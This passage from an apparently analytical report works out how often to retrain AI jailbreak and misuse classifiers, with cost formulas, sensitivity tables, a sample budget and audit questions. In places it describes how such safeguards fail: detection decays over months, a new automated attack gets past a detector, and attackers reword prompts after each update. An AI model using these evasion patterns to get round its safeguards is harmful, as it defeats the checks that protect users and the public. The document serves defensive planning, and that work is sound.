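A simple formula balances the cost of frequent updates against the misses that build up between them. Suppose the company updates the classifier every *T* months, and each update costs *C* and restores the original accuracy. Between updates, the miss rate rises by *r* a month. Attackers make *a* attempts a month, and each miss costs *h*.

After t months without an update, the miss rate is r × t above its starting level, so attackers get an extra a × r × t attempts through that month. Adding these up from 0 to T gives a·r·T²/2 extra misses per cycle, which cost a·r·h·T²/2. Dividing that and the cost of the update by T gives

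monthly cost = C/T + a·r·h·T/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + a·r·h/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval,

T = √(2C / (a·r·h)).

The only measured value in this example is r. The frozen detector in the jailbreak study went from missing 0.2% to missing 5.5% in nine months, or 0.59 percentage points a month, which makes r 0.0059. The rest is assumed: 100,000 attempts a month, $50 of harm per miss and $60,000 per update. The $60,000 consists of $25,000 for 10,000 labels, $20,000 of staff time, $10,000 for red-teaming and $5,000 for computing. Then

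T = √(2 × 60,000 / (100,000 × 0.0059 × 50)) = √(120,000 / 29,500) ≈ 2.0 months.

At that interval the total is about $59,500 a month, half for updates and half for extra misses. Updating every nine months would cost about $139,400 a month, nearly all of it from extra misses. Both totals exclude the 0.2% that gets past even a fresh classifier, which costs another $10,000 a month on any schedule.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

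| Change | Best interval | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 months | $59,500 |
| Decay is twice as fast | 1.4 months | $84,100 |
| Decay is half as fast | 2.9 months | $42,100 |
| A tenth as many attempts, or $5 per miss | 6.4 months | $18,800 |
| Ten times as many attempts, or $500 per miss | 19 days | $188,100 |
| An update costs $15,000 | 1.0 month | $29,700 |
| An update costs $240,000 | 4.0 months | $119,000 |

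Because of the square root, an assumption has to be wrong by a factor of four to change the best interval by a factor of two. Moderate mistakes in the interval are also cheap. Updating every month would cost about $75,000 a month and updating every four months about $74,000, only about a quarter more than the best schedule. A rough value for h is therefore enough to choose between one month and four, but a company does need to know whether a miss costs $5 or $500.

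Making updates cheaper helps more than refining the schedule. If automated tests and releases cut the cost of an update from $60,000 to $15,000, the company would save about $30,000 a month and could update twice as often.

The best interval also depends on whose losses count. If h includes only the company's own losses, perhaps $2 of the $50, the best interval rises to ten months. Extra misses would then cost about $149,000 a month in total, and the company would bear about $6,000 of that.

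### Updating when the evidence calls for it

Retraining on a fixed schedule is the simplest policy, but classifiers don't decay at a perfectly steady rate. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats each new batch of data as a choice between retraining and keeping the current model. It compares the cost of retraining with a staleness cost, which depends on the queries the model receives. If the old model's errors are on inputs unlike those queries, retraining brings little benefit. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds up retraining and performance costs over the whole period, so it counts any later costs of a decision that looks cheap this month.

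The formula implies that it is best to update when the extra misses since the last update have cost as much as one update. In the example, an update costs $60,000 and each miss costs $50, so that point comes at 1,200 extra misses. The owner can estimate the running total from audits and planted tests, and start an update when it approaches 1,200. If decay speeds up, the total reaches that level sooner. The estimate will be rough, so the company should also set a maximum interval between updates, such as four months.

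### Where the formula fails

**Sudden attacks.** The formula assumes that misses rise gradually, but the self-trained detector in the jailbreak study caught only 14% of successful prompts from one unfamiliar automated attack. If a similar attack spread overnight and made up a fifth of the 100,000 monthly attempts, the classifier would miss about 17,200 a month, at a cost of $860,000. With updates every two months, the next one would be a month away on average. A repair within three days would limit the cost to about $85,000, so the money should go to a fast response rather than more frequent scheduled updates.

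That response needs a reserve. If a company expects two emergencies a year and they arrive independently, money for four repairs would be enough in about 19 years out of 20. On average, half of it would be left over. Managers will be tempted to spend the surplus on something else, so it should carry over to the next year to prevent this.

An update may prompt attackers to find new wordings that get past the classifier. Suppose they need only one week after each update, and the miss rate climbs by 5 points in that week and then stays there. Updating every month instead of every two months would lower the average miss rate by only about 0.3 points, preventing roughly $14,400 of harm a month at an extra cost of $30,000. The company would do better to spend the $30,000 on a redesign or on account restrictions that make each new attempt harder.

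**Rare catastrophes.** Nobody can give h a usable value for the worst harms. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a month to get help with a biological weapon, with r and C as before. If one miss in a thousand leads to a disaster costing $10 billion, h is $10 million and the best interval is two weeks. If one miss in a million does, h is $10,000 and the best interval is 14 months. No evidence could settle which probability is closer to the truth, and the $10 billion figure is also a guess.

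Insurance can't supply a price either. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that no single insurer may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

### Limits first, then costs

For harms like these, the company should decide what it will tolerate before it calculates what that costs. It needs two limits, a maximum miss rate and a maximum repair time. If m₀ is the miss rate just after an update and M is the maximum, the longest safe interval under steady decay is

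T = (M − m₀) / r.

With m₀ at 0.2% and r at 0.59 points a month, a maximum miss rate of 2% allows about three months between updates, at a cost of $236,000 a year. A maximum of 1% allows only six weeks and costs $531,000 a year. Halving the maximum more than doubles the cost because the starting miss rate, m₀, takes up a larger share of it. Real attackers will probably cause faster decay than those in the jailbreak study, so the company should plan on a shorter interval than the formula gives.

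The company also has to show that it is within the limit. To be reasonably sure that the miss rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 harmful test items with no misses. If a biologist paid $200 an hour spends half an hour on each item, a new test set costs $30,000. Nine updates a year, each with its own test set, would add $270,000, which is more than the yearly cost of updating under the 2% limit.

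Most of the cost of guaranteeing a maximum repair time is staffing. A three-day limit has to hold over a holiday weekend, so at least two people must be able to retrain and release the classifier, and someone with authority to approve the release must be reachable. The company should time a practice repair once or twice a year.

If the total is too high, the company can narrow the product instead of relaxing the limits. It could block a whole subject, as Anthropic at first did with nearly all biology on Fable 5, or offer the risky capability only to customers it has checked. Both lead to lost sales and blocked work, but those losses are much easier to estimate than the damage from a disaster.

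### What companies disclose about safety spending

Anthropic's stock market filing gives an unusually detailed view of an AI company's costs. The company's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Franzen, these included $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Readers can't work out a safety budget from these categories, because a classifier's running costs would come under computing and the salary of the person responsible for it under personnel.

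The computing figure gives a rough upper limit on the cost of running the classifiers. Anthropic's newest classifiers for chemical and biological weapons add about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. If all $8.95 billion had been spent on running models with these classifiers, the classifiers would have accounted for about $90 million in six months. With the older system, which added 23.7%, they would have accounted for $1.7 billion. The true figures must be lower, because much of the computing goes to training and research, but at this scale running the classifiers could still easily cost many times more than labels and bounties.

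Computing is also scarce. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a company rents extra capacity at the last minute, an inefficient classifier costs more than the company's average computing price suggests.

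According to Dina, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so those customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate doesn't measure harm, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone, and all of a large customer's spending could be counted because of one bad conversation. But it shows how much revenue enforcement could put at risk, which is a good reason not to let managers with sales targets control the upkeep budget.

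Franzen also notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators of its models expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. An outside test may therefore cost the company more than the fee.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to what Anthropic would spend. The company has legal room to spend more on upkeep than upkeep saves it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the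 interests of people its conduct materially affects.

Social networks have published totals for safety spending, but these are hard to use for setting an upkeep budget. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year, and had around 40,000 people working on it. TikTok's Shou Chew expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. Meta's $5 billion works out at $125,000 a person, so much of it may be wages. Neither company's total separates reviewers from engineers or new systems from upkeep, and neither comes with a miss rate. The moderator counts that EU law requires don't give the cost of maintaining a classifier either.

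An owner deciding whether $500,000 or $5 million is right for one classifier would do better to add up the costs of its upkeep tasks, because these figures aren't enough to determine the right amount.

### A one-page sample budget

This invented budget covers one scam classifier at the service with 10 million conversations a day. Scammers make 100,000 attempts a month, or one conversation in 3,000, and the company updates the classifier every two months. Reviewers cost $50 an hour, and other staff cost $300,000 a year each.

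| Line | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 for each of six updates, at $2.50 | $150,000 |
| Audits | 200 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations a day, three minutes each | $274,000 |
| Staff | Two and a half full-time posts | $750,000 |
| Retraining | Computing for six updates, at $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Running costs | 1% of an assumed $36.5 million for running the model | $365,000 |
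| Red-teaming and bounties | $10,000 per update, plus $150,000 for bounties | $210,000 |
| Appeals | 100 a day, ten minutes each | $304,000 |
| Reserve | Four emergency repairs at $90,000 | $360,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.44 million** |

The six updates cost $360,000, including $120,000 of the staff line, or about 15% of the total. The update formula therefore determines only a small part of the budget. The decision to read only a sample of flags matters far more, because reading every flag would cost about $12 million a year, five times the total in the table.

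If traffic doubled and scams doubled with it, running costs and appeals would double. The best update interval would fall to about six weeks, which would raise the cost of updates by around 40%. The total would rise by only a third. A second classifier for a similar harm would need its own labels, audits, updates and owner, but it could share the on-call rota and part of the reserve. Companies with many small classifiers should check whether one model could replace several of them.

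If the company has to cut the budget, the owner should state what each cut would do to the miss rate, false alarms or repair time. For example, removing the $91,000 for reading unflagged conversations would not immediately raise the miss rate, but the company would take longer to notice if it rose.

### When to retire a classifier

Old classifiers cost money and can block legitimate work, but switching one off can reopen a weakness that everyone has forgotten. A company should retire a classifier only in one of these situations:

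- **A replacement covers the same harm.** In a silent trial, the new system catches nearly everything the old one catches, including old jailbreaks. Reviewers have read the cases that only the old classifier flagged.
- **The traffic or the rule has gone.** The company has withdrawn the product, or now permits what the classifier was built to block.
- **Nobody can maintain it.** The training data or expertise is missing, or the base model is no longer available. The company should build a replacement first unless the classifier is doing more harm than good.
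- **Its own contribution is too small.** Suppose a classifier costs $200,000 a year and catches 500 harmful conversations that no other safeguard would stop. At $50 each, it prevents $25,000 of harm. This test doesn't apply to catastrophic harms.

A low number of flags is not enough reason to cut a classifier's upkeep budget. The harm may be rare, attackers may have learned to evade the classifier, or the classifier may be deterring them. Red-teamers can help distinguish these cases by attacking a test copy of the product with the classifier on and then off.

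Once the company has decided to retire a classifier, the owner should find every system that uses its scores and tell that system's users the shutdown date. The classifier can then stop blocking but keep logging for perhaps three months, while reviewers check what gets through. After that, engineers should delete the old flags and settings and make any remaining request for a score return an error, because other systems would treat a default score of zero as safe. The company should also archive a copy of the classifier with its threshold and test set, in case it needs to restore it.

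### Questions for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer should ask for dated records as well as answers, and should choose which classifiers to examine instead of accepting the company's examples.

1. What share of conversations on each platform does the classifier score, according to billing records? Who approved each exemption, and when does it expire?
2. What were the miss rate and false alarm rate in the latest time-ordered test, at the live threshold? How many harmful items did the test contain?
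3. How many of the newest harmful examples came from somewhere other than the classifier's own flags?
4. How long did each repair in the past year take, from the first report to full release? What caused the slowest one?
5. Which values of a, r, h and C lie behind the update schedule, and does h include losses to people outside the company?
6. For harms with no usable price, who set the maximum miss rate and repair time? What happened the last time the company exceeded either?
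7. When did the deputy last complete an update without the owner's help?
8. How many appeals succeeded, and did any of them lead to a change in the classifier?
9. Which budget lines did managers cut in the past year, and did anyone estimate the extra misses beforehand?
10. How much of the emergency reserve did the company spend, and where did the rest go?
11. Which classifiers has the company retired, and what now catches the harm they used to catch?
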